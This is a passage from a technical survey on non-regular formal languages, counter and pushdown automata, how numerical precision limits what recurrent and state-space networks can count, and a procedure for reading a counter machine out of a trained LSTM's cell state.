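# Recovering counter and stack machines from networks trained on non-regular languages

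## Non-regular languages, the machines that accept them, and extraction

A formal language is a set of strings over a finite alphabet, and a machine accepts the language when it accepts every string in the set and rejects all others. The simplest machine of this kind is the deterministic finite automaton, or DFA. It has a finite set of states, including one start state and some accepting states, and a table that gives the next state for every pair of current state and input symbol. It reads a string once, from left to right, and accepts the string if it ends in an accepting state. The current state is its only memory. The regular languages are those that some DFA accepts.

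Many simple languages are not regular. Checking that a string is a run of a's followed by the same number of b's requires a counter with no upper limit, and checking that two types of brackets are nested correctly requires a stack. Neural networks trained on examples of such languages often correctly classify strings much longer than those they were trained on, and researchers have tried to work out what machine, if any, a trained network implements. Formal languages suit this work because researchers can compute the correct answer for every string.

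### The languages

Most of the experiments draw on a small stock of languages. In the first two, n is at least 1.

| Language | Strings in it | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| aⁿbⁿ | n a's, then n b's | `aabb` | `aab` |
| aⁿbⁿcⁿ | n a's, then n b's, then n c's | `aabbcc` | `aabbc` |
| Dyck-1 | correctly nested brackets of one type | `(()())` | `())(` |
| Dyck-2 | correctly nested brackets of two types | `([])` | `([)]` |
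| Dyck-(k,m), here with k = 2 and m = 2 | Dyck-k with at most m brackets open at once | `([])[]` | `([()])` |
| Shuffle-k, here with k = 2 | k Dyck-1 strings, each with its own brackets, interleaved in any way | `([)]` | `])[(` |

Suzgun, Gehrmann and colleagues (2019), in *LSTM Networks Can Perform Dynamic Counting*, give a simple test for Dyck-1. A running total goes up by 1 at each opening bracket and down by 1 at each closing bracket. A string is in Dyck-1 if the total never falls below zero and ends at zero. The string `())(` has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but fails because the total reaches −1 at the third symbol. Tiwari, Gupta and Hahn (2025), in *Emergent Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers*, explain that Shuffle-k needs k such totals, one for each bracket type.

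Every Dyck-2 string is in Shuffle-2, but Dyck-2 also requires each closing bracket to match the most recent bracket still open. This rules out `([)]`, which is in Shuffle-2. After the prefix `([`, the next closing bracket must be `]` in Dyck-2 but can be `]` or `)` in Shuffle-2.

A context-free grammar can also specify Dyck-2. It has three rewriting rules: S → ε, S → (S)S and S → [S]S, where ε is the empty string and S marks a place still to be filled. Starting from a single S and rewriting until no S remains produces exactly the Dyck-2 strings. The context-free languages are those that have a grammar of this form, with one symbol on the left of each arrow, and they include all the regular languages.

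The depth limit in Dyck-(k,m) makes the language regular, because a DFA can use one state for each possible list of open brackets, and there are only 1 + k + k² + … + kᵐ such lists. For Dyck-(2,3) that makes 15 states, plus one for rejection. *RNNs can generate bounded hierarchical languages with optimal memory* (Hewitt, Hahn and colleagues, 2020) introduced the limit because human languages rarely nest clauses in the middle of other clauses more than three deep.

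### Why no finite automaton accepts aⁿbⁿ

No DFA accepts aⁿbⁿ, because it would need a different state for each number of a's it reads, and a DFA has only finitely many states. For example, if aa and aaa led to the same state, the DFA would have to accept both aabb and aaabb or reject both, but only aabb is in the language. The same argument applies to any two different numbers i and j, since aⁱbⁱ is in the language and aʲbⁱ is not.

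Putting a ceiling on the count makes the language regular again, and the number of states required can be calculated exactly. For the language of all strings aʲbʲ with j from 1 to n, the DFA needs a start state and a state for each of a, aa, and so on up to aⁿ, which is n + 1 states. Once the b's begin, the DFA only has to track how many are still missing, from n − 1 down to 0, which adds n more. The total is 2n + 1 live states, meaning states from which acceptance is still possible, plus one reject state for strings that can no longer be accepted.

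For n = 256, this comes to 514 states. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition*, trained a small recurrent network on aⁿbⁿ with n up to 100, and it generalised well up to n = 256.

### Counter machines

A counter machine does the same work with far fewer states. It is a finite automaton with k integer counters, all starting at zero. Weiss and colleagues use a simplified version, which three rules define, with Σ as the alphabet and Q as the set of states:

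- The update rule u: Σ → {−1, +1, ×0, ×1}ᵏ gives, for each input symbol, what happens to each counter: down one, up one, reset to zero, or no change.
- The transition rule δ: Q × Σ × {0,1}ᵏ → Q gives the next state from the current state, the input symbol and a zero test on each counter. The test yields 0 for a counter that stands at zero and 1 for any other value.
- The acceptance rule F ⊆ Q × {0,1}ᵏ lists the combinations of final state and zero-test results that count as acceptance.

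The machine can never look up whether a counter stands at 5 or at 500. It can only tell zero from non-zero.

For aⁿbⁿ one counter and three states are enough. The machine stays in q_a while it reads a's and moves to q_b at the first b. If an a turns up after a b, it moves to q_r and stays there. Each a raises the counter and each b lowers it. The machine accepts if it ends in q_b with the counter at zero. Here is its run on `aabb`:

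| Symbol read | State | Counter |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | q_a | 0 |
| a | q_a | 1 |
| a | q_a | 2 |
| b | q_b | 1 |
| b | q_b | 0 |

The machine accepts `aabb`. The run on `aab` stops one row earlier, in q_b with the counter at 1, so the machine rejects it. The states are needed to reject strings like `aabbab`, which also brings the counter back to zero but leaves the machine in q_r. With the counter, these three states handle every n, whereas the DFA needed 514 states to handle n up to 256.

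In this machine, the zero test matters only at the end of the string. Dyck-1 also needs it mid-string, because the machine must enter its reject state if it reads a closing bracket while the counter is at zero.

Definitions of counter machines differ in ways that affect which languages the machines accept. *On the Linguistic Capacity of Real-Time Counter Automata* (Merrill, 2020) studies a general version in which the update may also depend on the state and the zero tests, and may add or subtract any fixed integer. Merrill proves that this machine is strictly stronger than the simplified one, using strings of m a's followed by 2m b's. The general machine recognizes these strings by adding 2 for each a and subtracting 1 for each b. In the simplified machine, a counter that is never reset holds the number of a's times −1, 0 or 1, plus the number of b's times −1, 0 or 1. A zero test can therefore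 check whether the two numbers are equal, but not whether one is double the other.

### Pushdown automata

A pushdown automaton is a finite automaton with a stack, which is a list of symbols that the automaton can read and change only at one end, the top. Its transition rule uses the current state, the input symbol and the top stack symbol to determine the next state and whether to push a symbol, pop the top one or leave the stack unchanged.

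For Dyck-2 the automaton pushes every opening bracket. When it reads a closing bracket it inspects the top of the stack. If the matching opening bracket is there, it pops it; if something else is there, or nothing, it moves to a reject state for good. It accepts if it has not rejected and the stack is empty at the end. The runs on `([])` and `([)]`, with the top of the stack on the right, part ways at the third symbol:

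| Step | Reading `([])` | Stack after | Reading `([)]` | Stack after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `(` push | `(` | `(` push | `(` |
| 2 | `[` push | `([` | `[` push | `([` |
| 3 | `]` pop | `(` | `)` no match | reject |
| 4 | `)` pop | empty, accept | `]` | reject |

In a Dyck language, the input symbol alone determines whether the automaton pushes or pops. This property gives visibly pushdown languages their name and makes them easier to learn than context-free languages in general.

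A counter is a special case of a stack. Suzgun and colleagues define a one-counter automaton as a pushdown automaton whose stack can hold only one kind of symbol. Because the entries are all identical, the only information the stack holds is its height, which is a count.

### Counters and stacks do not form a ladder

Finite automata are weaker than one-counter machines, which are weaker than stack machines. This order no longer holds for machines with two or more counters.

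The language aⁿbⁿcⁿ is not context-free, so no pushdown automaton accepts it. An automaton that pops its stack to check the b's against the a's has an empty stack when it reaches the c's, so it has nothing left to compare them with. A machine with two counters can accept the language. Each a raises the first counter, each b lowers the first and raises the second, and each c lowers the second, while the machine's states check that the letters come in the right order. On `aabbcc`, the counters go from (0,0) through (1,0), (2,0), (1,1), (0,2) and (0,1) back to (0,0).

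The result is reversed for palindromes, which a pushdown automaton can recognize but a simplified counter machine cannot. The palindromes here are strings of a's and b's with an x in the middle, where the second half mirrors the first. A pushdown automaton pushes the first half onto its stack, then pops each symbol to compare it with the second half. Weiss and colleagues use a counting argument to show that counters can't do this task. After n symbols each counter lies between −n and n, so a simplified machine with k counters and |Q| states can be in at most |Q|·(2n + 1)ᵏ different configurations. There are 2ⁿ possible first halves, and 2ⁿ eventually outgrows any such polynomial. With four states and two counters it does so at n = 12, when there are 4,096 first halves and at most 2,500 configurations. Two different first halves must then lead to the same configuration, after which the machine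 accepts or rejects both on any given continuation. If that continuation is x followed by the mirror image of one of them, the machine gets one of the two strings wrong, because only one is a palindrome.

Counters fail on Dyck-2 for the same reason. There are 2ⁿ ways to open n brackets of two types, and each requires a different closing sequence.

All of this assumes that the machine runs in real time, meaning it takes one step per input symbol. *Counter Machines and Counter Languages* (Fischer, Meyer and Rosenberg, 1968), the paper behind most later definitions, proves that a one-way counter machine needs time exponential in the string's length to recognise palindromes with a marked middle. It also cites Marvin Minsky's result that counter machines with no time limit are as powerful as Turing machines. Recurrent networks normally take one step per symbol too, so the real-time results are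 the relevant ones.

A counter machine can also recognize well-formed expressions while representing very little of their structure. Fischer and colleagues show that one counter is enough to check whether an arithmetic expression in prefix notation, where each operator comes before its arguments, is well formed. Merrill proves that no real-time counter machine can decide whether a Boolean expression in the same notation is true. A network that perfectly separates well-formed expressions from malformed ones may therefore track only a count.

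### Three recurrent networks

A recurrent network reads a string one symbol at a time and updates a vector of numbers, its state, at each step. A classifier then accepts or rejects the string based on the final state. The three common designs differ in how they update the state. Below, xₜ is the vector that encodes the symbol at step t, and hₜ is the state after that step. Training adjusts the entries of the matrices W and U and the vectors b. The symbol ∘ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The function σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and tanh maps it into the range from −1 to 1.

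The simple recurrent network, or Elman network, has a single equation:

```
hₜ = tanh(W xₜ + U hₜ₋₁ + b)
```

It mixes the new symbol with the old state and squashes the result, and it does so again at every step.

The gated recurrent unit, or GRU, adds two gates, which are vectors with entries between 0 and 1:

```
zₜ = σ(Wᶻxₜ + Uᶻhₜ₋₁ + bᶻ)
rₜ = σ(Wʳxₜ + Uʳhₜ₋₁ + bʳ)
h̃ₜ = tanh(Wʰxₜ + Uʰ(rₜ ∘ hₜ₋₁) + bʰ)
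hₜ = zₜ ∘ hₜ₋₁ + (1 − zₜ) ∘ h̃ₜ
```

The reset gate r controls how much of the old state goes into the candidate h̃, the proposed new content. The update gate z then blends the old state with the candidate, keeping the old value where z is near 1 and replacing it with the candidate's where z is near 0.

The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, has three gates and a second vector c, the cell state:

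```
fₜ = σ(Wᶠxₜ + Uᶠhₜ₋₁ + bᶠ)
iₜ = σ(Wⁱxₜ + Uⁱhₜ₋₁ + bⁱ)
oₜ = σ(Wᵒxₜ + Uᵒhₜ₋₁ + bᵒ)
c̃ₜ = tanh(Wᶜxₜ + Uᶜhₜ₋₁ + bᶜ)
cₜ = fₜ ∘ cₜ₋₁ + iₜ ∘ c̃ₜ
hₜ = oₜ ∘ tanh(cₜ)
```

In an LSTM, the forget gate f sets how much of the old cell state is kept, the input gate i sets how much of the candidate c̃ is added, and the output gate o sets how much of the cell state the rest of the network receives. The forget and input gates are independent, so when both are 1 and the candidate is +1 or −1, a cell value moves up or down by exactly one. This lets an LSTM keep a count. A GRU has no comparable way to count, because its weights on old and new content add up to 1 and its state always stays between −1 and 1.

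### Extraction and L*

Extraction means building a symbolic machine or grammar that reproduces a trained network's behaviour, so that people can inspect the machine instead. Older methods divide the space of state vectors into regions, treat each region as a state of a DFA, and run the network to find the transitions between them. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, note that if the regions are fixed in advance, the method cannot detect when they are too coarse. Splitting every dimension into equal intervals also becomes impractical for large networks, because the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. The extracted machine is meant to describe the network, even where the network differs from the target language. Adriaensen and Maene (2024), in *Extracting Moore Machines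 from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples*, distinguish two reasons why an extracted automaton might not match that language: the network may have learned the wrong language, which is not a fault of the extraction method, or the method may have misdescribed the network.

The method of Weiss and colleagues uses L*, an algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987. In L*, a learner tries to identify an unknown regular language by asking a teacher two kinds of question. A membership query asks whether a given string is in the language. An equivalence query asks whether a proposed DFA is correct, and if it is not, the teacher returns a counterexample, a string on which the DFA is wrong. The learner keeps a table with prefixes as rows and suffixes as columns, and each cell records whether the prefix followed by the suffix is in the language. Prefixes with identical rows count as the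 same state. The learner asks membership queries until the table is closed (adding one symbol to a listed prefix always leads to a row that some listed prefix already has) and consistent (prefixes with identical rows still have identical rows after the same symbol is added to each). The table then defines a DFA, which the learner submits as an equivalence query. If the teacher returns a counterexample, the learner uses it to enlarge the table and repeats the process. Membership queries alone cannot identify the language, as lecture notes from the University of Warsaw explain, because infinitely many regular languages fit any finite set of answers. When the teacher is a network, membership queries are easy to answer by running the network on the string. Equivalence queries are harder, and in practice a search or a random sample replaces them, so a DFA that passes is not proven to agree with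 the network on every string.

### When no finite automaton is the right answer

L* is guaranteed to terminate only if the teacher's language is regular. If the teacher is a network that has learned aⁿbⁿ over a long range of n, each DFA the learner proposes will be right up to some n and wrong just after it. The next counterexample leads to a larger DFA that fails at a slightly larger n. *Synthesizing Context-free Grammars from Recurrent Neural Networks* (Yellin and Weiss, 2021) describes aⁿbⁿ as an infinite series of DFAs in which the i-th accepts aʲbʲ for j from 1 to i. No DFA in the series accepts the whole language, but a person can easily see the rule by looking at a few of them.

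Real networks store each number in a fixed number of bits. As Hewitt and colleagues note, a network with d such numbers of p bits each can be in at most 2^(dp) configurations, so it is strictly a finite automaton. An LSTM with ten cell values and ten hidden values at 32 bits has up to 2⁶⁴⁰ configurations. A DFA that matches the network exactly therefore always exists in principle, but it may be far too large to write down or learn from. The three-state counter machine is easy to read, but unlike the network, it is correct for every n.

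da Silva and Yovine (2026), in *Learning of Tree Automata applied to Neural Language Acceptors*, give a rule of thumb for choosing the kind of machine: regular models suffice for networks trained on inputs without recursive structure, and inputs with nesting call for visibly pushdown grammars. That leaves open what one can actually recover from a given network when a finite automaton is the wrong kind of answer, and whether the recovered machine describes the network itself, its behaviour up to some length, or only the language it was trained to imitate.

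## Which machine a network can hold at a given numerical precision

Every extraction method assumes a particular kind of machine. L* can only return a DFA, and a search for counters can only find counters. The network's update equation and number format narrow the choice. The update equation limits how the state can change in one step, and the number format limits how many different values the state can take.

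### An LSTM cell as a counter

Weiss and colleagues show that a single cell value in an LSTM can perform every operation of their simplified counter machine. The cell update, f·c + i·c̃, needs only four settings of the forget gate f, the input gate i and the candidate c̃:

| Operation | f | i | c̃ | New cell value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add 1 | 1 | 1 | +1 | c + 1 |
| Subtract 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | c − 1 |
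| Hold | 1 | 0 | any | c |
| Reset | 0 | 0 | any | 0 |

Every gate in the table is saturated, meaning it sits at one of its two limits. Large weights produce saturation, and small changes to them hardly move the gates, so the solution is fairly easy to reach and keep. For aⁿbⁿ, one could set the biases of both gates to 20, the candidate's weight to +10 for a and −10 for b, and all recurrent weights to zero. In 32-bit arithmetic, σ(20) and tanh(10) both round to 1, so each a adds exactly 1 and each b subtracts exactly 1.

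The rest of the network receives the cell state c only through h = o·tanh(c). With the output gate o at 1, a count of 0 gives 0 and a count of 1 gives 0.76, so zero is easy to distinguish from other whole numbers. The final classifier and the next step's gates both take h as input, so the classification and the next update can both depend on whether the count is zero.

The gates can also use h to change the direction of counting. Weiss and colleagues mention aⁿbaⁿ, a language that LSTMs can learn, in which the counter must go up for each a before the b and down for each a after it. Their simplified machine cannot do this, because its update rule depends only on the input symbol.

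Small changes to the LSTM affect whether it can count and how it can compare counters. Some variants tie the input gate to the forget gate, so that i = 1 − f. A cell that keeps its full old value then has an input gate of zero, so it cannot add to that value, which counting requires. Other variants use the cell state c instead of tanh(c) in the output, which lets them compare two counters with each other as well as with zero.

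### Tanh, GRU and ReLU networks

A simple recurrent network with tanh has to keep its count between −1 and 1. Suppose one unit computes tanh(h + 0.1) for each a and tanh(h − 0.1) for each b, starting from 0. Its value is 0.289 after `aaa`, rather than 0.3, and −0.014 after `aaabbb`, rather than 0. On a long run of a's the value levels off at about 0.61, so long runs all give nearly the same value. Smaller steps only postpone the problem. Training can find steps that work for the lengths in the training set but fail on longer strings.

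A network could instead store the count in binary across several units, with positive values for 1 and negative values for 0. Weiss and colleagues prove that a tanh network cannot run such a counter with three or more digits if one symbol raises the count and another lowers it. In every state, the sums inside the tanh for the two symbols differ by the same vector. From 1 (001), the raising symbol must lead to 010 and the lowering symbol to 000, so the vector's middle entry must be positive. From 3 (011), they must lead to 100 and 010, so the same entry must be negative.

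A GRU's values also stay between −1 and 1. It could count by dividing a value by k at each symbol, with the update gate at 1/k and the candidate at 0. This requires a precise gate value well away from 0 and 1. Counting down would need a second value, because the GRU has no operation that multiplies by k. In Weiss and colleagues' experiments, a GRU trained on aⁿbⁿ with n up to 100 accepted strings with one extra b once n passed 38.

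The ReLU function, max(0, x), has no upper limit, so a simple recurrent network that uses it in place of tanh can count. ReLU cuts off negative values, so each counter needs two units. One unit adds 1 for every increase, the other adds 1 for every decrease, and the count is the difference between them. On `aabb` the pair goes through (1,0), (2,0), (2,1) and (2,2). Neither unit goes down, so this counter reaches the limit of the number format sooner than an LSTM cell does. On a long run of `()()()`, the LSTM cell alternates between 1 and 0 while both ReLU units grow with the length of the string. ReLU networks are also hard to train, because their gradients tend to explode.

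### State complexity

In *Sequential Neural Networks as Automata*, Merrill (2019) uses this saturation of gates to define when a network accepts a language. If all of a network's weights are multiplied by N and N grows without limit, the gates go to 0 or 1 and the candidates to −1 or +1, so the network becomes a discrete machine. The network accepts a language if its output in this limit is 1 for every string in the language and 0 for every other string.

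The state complexity of a network is the number of different values that its state can take in this limit on strings of length n, for whichever weights θ make that number largest:

```
M(hₙ) = max over θ of |{ lim N→∞ of hₙ(x) with weights Nθ : x has length n }|
```

In the limit, each step of an LSTM multiplies a cell value by 0 or 1 and then adds −1, 0 or 1. Each step therefore adds at most two new possible values, one more than the previous maximum and one less than the previous minimum. A cell that starts at 0 has at most 2n + 1 possible values after n steps, and k cells together have at most (2n + 1)ᵏ, which is O(nᵏ). A tanh network with k units has at most 2ᵏ states and a GRU at most 3ᵏ, however long the string is.

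The LSTM's bound has the same form as the bound for a counter machine with k counters, and it rules out palindromes with a marked middle (w#wᴿ) for the same reason. After reading a first half of length n, a saturated LSTM with ten cells has at most (2n + 1)¹⁰ combinations of cell values and 2¹⁰ settings of its output gates. The 2ⁿ possible first halves outnumber the product of these from n = 85.

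Merrill arranges the architectures in a hierarchy:

```
regular = tanh network = GRU  ⊂  simplified counter  ⊆  LSTM  ⊆  CL
```

The first version of the paper called CL the "real-time counter languages" without defining them. A later footnote states that whether the claim holds depends on the definition of a counter language, and redefines CL as the languages that a real-time machine can recognise with O(log n) bits of memory. So the theory shows that a saturated LSTM can do at least what a simplified counter machine does, and has no more memory than a few counters would provide. It does not show that every such LSTM is a counter machine under any particular textbook definition.

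Trained networks can also use values between the limits. Merrill trained tanh, GRU and LSTM language models with two hidden units to predict the next symbol of aⁿbⁿc, with n from 5 to 1,000, and tested them with n from 2,000 to 2,200. All three predicted the c correctly every time, even though the tanh network and the GRU are finite-state according to the theory. Merrill then added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the state at each step. Overall accuracy fell to 49.9% for the tanh network and 53.9% for the GRU, but stayed at 99.9% for the LSTM.

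GRUs and tanh networks can therefore count a long way, but their encoding of the count is fragile, and someone who extracts a machine from one of them is unlikely to find a unit that goes up by one at each a. Merrill suspects that Weiss and colleagues saw worse results from GRUs because they trained them on accept-or-reject labels, which may be harder to learn from than next-symbol prediction.

### Three assumptions about precision

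What a recurrent network can compute depends on the assumptions made about its arithmetic. Nowak, Cotterell and Boumasmoud (2026) point out in *An Algebraic View of the Expressivity of Recurrent Language Models* that some authors call these networks Turing-complete and others call them finite automata, and that both are right under their own assumptions. Three such assumptions are common.

With unlimited precision, each number in the state can have as many digits as the computation requires. Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag proved in 1992 that a recurrent network of this kind can simulate a Turing machine. Merrill notes that the proof also allows the network to keep computing for any number of steps after the input ends, which trained networks normally do not do.

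With logarithmic precision, each number gets O(log n) bits on an input of length n, which is as many as a counter needs. Merrill's limit construction uses no more than this. Merrill, Jiang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Why Are Linear RNNs More Parallelizable?* that nonlinear recurrent networks with this precision can solve problems as hard as any that a Turing machine can solve with O(log n) bits of working memory, given a suitable encoding of the input. With polynomially many bits, these networks can solve problems as hard as any solvable in polynomial time.

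With fixed precision, the number of bits used to store each value doesn't depend on the length of the string. Every recurrent network is then strictly a finite automaton, so Merrill's hierarchy collapses and LSTMs, GRUs and tanh networks all recognise only regular languages. They still differ in how far they can count before they run out of distinct values.

The title of the 2018 paper by Weiss and colleagues refers to finite precision, which is easy to misread as a fixed number of bits. The paper's claim that an LSTM can count without bound would then be false, but it holds if the cell always has enough bits for its current count, which amounts to logarithmic precision. Nowak and colleagues list the paper among several that do not specify the details of their finite-precision arithmetic, and they argue that rounding, overflow and the order of operations are part of the network under analysis.

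### What a count costs in bits

A counter that adds 1 at each step needs about log₂ n bits to reach n, or 9 bits for 256 and 20 for a million.

A network can also count by starting with the number 1, halving it for each a, and doubling it for each b. It accepts if the number ends at 1. After n halvings the number is 2⁻ⁿ, which has n digits after the binary point. Counting to 256 this way takes about 256 bits.

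Simple recurrent networks trained on aⁿbⁿ use a code of this type. Wiles and Elman (1995), in *Learning to count without a counter*, trained 20 networks with two hidden units to predict the next symbol in sequences of aⁿbⁿ strings with n up to 11. They found that both units oscillated, although they had expected a unit whose value rose with each a. Rodriguez, Wiles and Elman (1999), in *A recurrent neural network that learns to count*, used dynamical systems theory to explain how such networks count up and down.

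Wiles, Blair and Bodén analyse one of these networks in detail in *Representation Beyond Finite States*. While the network reads a's, its state approaches a fixed point, which another a would leave unchanged. Each a multiplies the state's displacement from this point by about −0.775, so the state alternates between the point's two sides. The first b moves the state close to a second fixed point, which repels it. The closer the a's brought the state to the first point, the closer it now lies to the second. Each further b multiplies the displacement from the second point by about −1.36. Because 0.775 × 1.36 is close to 1, the b's undo the contraction at nearly the same rate as the a's produced it. After the last b, the state crosses the line where the network's prediction changes from b to a. Wiles and Elman compare the process to winding up a spring and letting it unwind.

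The two rates have to match. *Representing the Structure of a Simple Context-Free Language* (1995) compares four networks with the same architecture:

| Largest n | Rate for a | Rate for b that would match | Actual rate for b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.242 | 4.1 | 1.29 |
| 8 | 0.408 | 2.45 | 0.832 |
| 16 | −0.7095 | −1.41 | −1.455 |
| 25 | −0.637 | −1.57 | −1.536 |

If the rate for a is r, each a uses log₂(1/|r|) bits of precision, which is 1 bit for exact halving and 0.65 bits for the network that reached n = 25. By the 25th a, that network's distance has shrunk by a factor of about 79,000, so it needs more than 16 bits of precision, while an LSTM cell can count to 25 in 5 bits.

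Using floating-point numbers does not greatly reduce the number of bits this code needs. A floating-point number can shrink towards zero with few extra bits, because its exponent records its size, but the fixed points of these networks are not at zero. The attracting point that Wiles and colleagues describe has a coordinate of 0.44, and near 0.44 neighbouring 32-bit numbers are 2⁻²⁵ apart. If the state starts 0.5 away from the point and each a multiplies this offset by −0.775, the size of the offset falls below that spacing at the 66th a.

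A rate closer to −1 would use fewer bits per symbol, but it is harder to train. At exactly −1 the fixed point changes from attracting to repelling, so the best weights lie beside a boundary where the network's behaviour changes abruptly. Wiles and colleagues blame this for the instability of training. In Wiles and Elman's experiment, 4 of the 20 networks handled n = 12 after two million training symbols, and one handled n = 18. After another million symbols, none got past n = 11. They then adjusted the recurrent weights of their best network by hand and reached n = 85.

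Other researchers used a hill-climbing search, which keeps new weights only if they predict better, and one of their networks reached n = 49. Wiles and colleagues accept that at finite precision this network is a DFA with about 100 states. They prefer to describe it by four directions of contraction and expansion, because that description is much shorter and explains why the network works on strings longer than those it was trained on.

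A stack needs more numerical precision than a count because it has to preserve the order of its entries. Siegelmann's Turing-machine construction stores a stack of binary digits in a single number g and pushes a 0 by replacing g with g/4 + 1/4. If the stack starts empty, at g = 0, pushing 0 repeatedly gives 0.01, 0.0101 and 0.010101 in binary. After m pushes, g has 2m − 1 binary digits from its first 1 to its last.

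Weiss and colleagues estimate that a 32-bit float can take roughly 15 such pushes, but the exact number is 12. The float stores a number's digits (its significand) with 24 bits of precision, counting a leading 1 that the format does not store. Twelve pushes need 23 bits and thirteen need 25. On the thirteenth push, rounding drops the final digit and returns the previous number, so a stack of thirteen zeros looks the same as a stack of twelve.

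Simple trained networks sometimes encode more than a plain count. *Recurrent Neural Networks Can Learn to Implement Symbol-Sensitive Counting* (Rodriguez and Wiles, 1997) reports one that learned a simple palindrome language this way.

### Where floating-point counters stall

A format with p bits of significand can represent every whole number up to 2ᵖ. Just above 2ᵖ, neighbouring representable numbers are 2 apart, so 2ᵖ + 1 falls halfway between two of them. The standard rounding rule breaks the tie by picking the neighbour whose significand ends in 0, which is 2ᵖ, so adding 1 repeatedly never takes the total past 2ᵖ.

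| Format | Significand bits | Adding 1 stalls at | Exact pushes of g/4 + 1/4 | tanh(count) rounds to 1 from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bfloat16 | 8 | 256 | 4 | 4 |
| float16 | 11 | 2,048 | 6 | 5 |
| float32 | 24 | 16,777,216 | 12 | 10 |
| float64 | 53 | about 9 × 10¹⁵ | 27 | 20 |

Smaller steps do not help. A counter that moves by 1/2 in bfloat16 stalls at 128, which is again 256 steps.

An LSTM with a perfect counter for aⁿbⁿ and a cell state in bfloat16 is correct up to n = 256. On 300 a's followed by 300 b's, the cell sticks at 256 on the way up and ends at −44, so the network rejects a string it should accept. It also wrongly accepts 300 a's followed by 256 b's. The language it accepts consists of aⁿbⁿ for n up to 256, plus every string of more than 256 a's followed by exactly 256 b's. A DFA for this language is the 514-state machine for n up to 256 with one transition changed, so that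 after the 256th a, further a's loop in place instead of leading to the reject state.

The LSTM that Weiss and colleagues trained also went wrong beyond n = 256, but this is a coincidence. It failed because of drift, the error that builds up when a counter's upward and downward steps are not exactly equal.

The last column of the table concerns how much of the count is available to the rest of the network. In float32, tanh(9) is 0.99999994 and tanh(10) is exactly 1. The cell still holds different numbers for counts of 12 and 500, but the classifier and the gates receive the same value for both. They can test for zero and recognise a few small counts, but they cannot distinguish large ones. A counter machine works under nearly the same restriction, which is a good reason to look for one in an LSTM.

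In *Precision, Stability, and Generalization*, Dave, Giles and colleagues (2024) see this bottleneck as a cause of failure. In their experiments, the hidden state saturated before the count was complete. Once the outputs for neighbouring counts differ by less than the classifier's precision, the classifier cannot separate them. They trained LSTMs on aⁿbⁿcⁿ with strings of up to 40 symbols and tested them on strings of 41 to 500. Mean accuracy was 99.3% when the negative examples were random strings and 74.4% when they were near misses, such as strings with one a too few and one b too many.

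That drop suggests that many of the trained networks had counts that did not return cleanly to zero. Saturation alone cannot explain it, because an ideal pair of counters ends at zero on a correct string and at least 1 away from zero on a near miss, and tanh separates those values easily.

### Linear recurrent and state-space models

Recent work has turned to linear recurrent networks, a family that includes state-space models such as Mamba. Merrill and colleagues write their update as

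```
Sₜ = A(xₜ) Sₜ₋₁ + b(xₜ)
```

where A and b depend only on the current input and no squashing function acts on the state. This form lets hardware process the positions of a sequence in parallel. If A leaves an entry of the state unchanged and b adds 1 or −1 to it, the entry is a counter. As in the simplified counter machine, the current input alone determines the update. For a language like aⁿbaⁿ, a lower layer would have to mark whether the b has gone by.

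*On the Expressiveness of State Space Models via Temporal Logics* (2026) reports that a state-space model with a fixed number of bits can use such counters to check conditions in which no count is subtracted and the threshold is a constant, such as "at least five a's". With logarithmic precision, it can also check differences, such as whether the number of a's minus the number of b's is zero. Recognising aⁿbⁿ at every length requires checking a difference.

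Many of the other results concern modulo counters, which track a count only up to its remainder. The simplest is parity, which asks whether the number of 1s in a string is even. Parity is a regular language that a DFA can recognise with only two states, but some linear networks cannot recognise it. *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (2026) summarises a 2025 result by Grazzi and colleagues that, at finite precision, a linear network cannot solve parity if its matrices A have only positive eigenvalues (the factors by which a matrix scales the state along particular directions). A negative eigenvalue makes parity easy, since multiplying the state by −1 at each 1 flips its sign.

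DeltaNet, a widely used linear design, updates its state with a matrix that scales one direction by 1 − β. Merrill and colleagues report that at fixed precision DeltaNet cannot recognise parity when β lies between 0 and 1, but can when β may go up to 2, which allows 1 − β to be negative.

The number format can matter as much as the architecture. Nowak and colleagues show that a diagonal state-space model in which each state entry has its own non-negative multiplier cannot implement any modulo counter with an even modulus in floating-point arithmetic. With unsigned integers, the same architecture can implement all of them. Overflow illustrates how integers can help. If 8-bit unsigned values wrap around from 255 to 0, adding 128 for every symbol makes a value alternate between 0 and 128. Converting a trained model from one format to another could therefore change which machine it implements.

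The rule about eigenvalues has exceptions too. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) constructs a version of DeltaNet with no negative eigenvalues that recognises strings of an even number of a's, using fixed-point numbers in steps of 1/25. It also gives a more general linear network, again without negative eigenvalues, that recognises repetitions of `abab` even in exact arithmetic.

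## Reading a counter machine out of an LSTM's cell state

With access to a trained LSTM's internals, one can look for its counters directly. Training usually leaves the gates nearly saturated, so the cell values are only close to whole multiples of a fixed step. Reading out the machine mostly means finding that step and rounding each cell value to the nearest multiple.

The first LSTMs trained on such languages date from 2001. Gers and Schmidhuber, in *Long Short-Term Memory Learns Context Free and Context Sensitive Languages*, reported what they believed were the first recurrent networks to learn aⁿbⁿcⁿ. After each symbol, their networks predicted the set of symbols that could come next, rather than answering yes or no. Several later studies adopted this scheme, and it affects what an extracted machine contains.

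### The procedure

1. Run the network on many long strings, including strings that it should reject, and record the cell state c after every symbol.
2. For each cell, compute the change at every step. Group the changes by the symbol just read and by the phase, meaning the part of the string the network is in (for aⁿbⁿ, before or after the first b). A cell is a candidate counter if the changes within each group are nearly equal and a long run of one symbol moves its value steadily away from where it began.
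3. Find the cell's step size, which is the largest number that divides all of its typical changes.
4. Divide the cell's value by the step size and round to the nearest whole number. The result is the count.
5. Group the values of the remaining cells into clusters. Each cluster is a control state.
6. For each combination of control state, symbol and zero test, write down the next control state and the change in the count. For each combination of control state and zero test, write down the network's answer.

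The first step uses the cell state c because the hidden state h flattens large counts. Dave and colleagues note that this flattening also helps, because a saturated h keeps the gates stable, which keeps the steps in c consistent.

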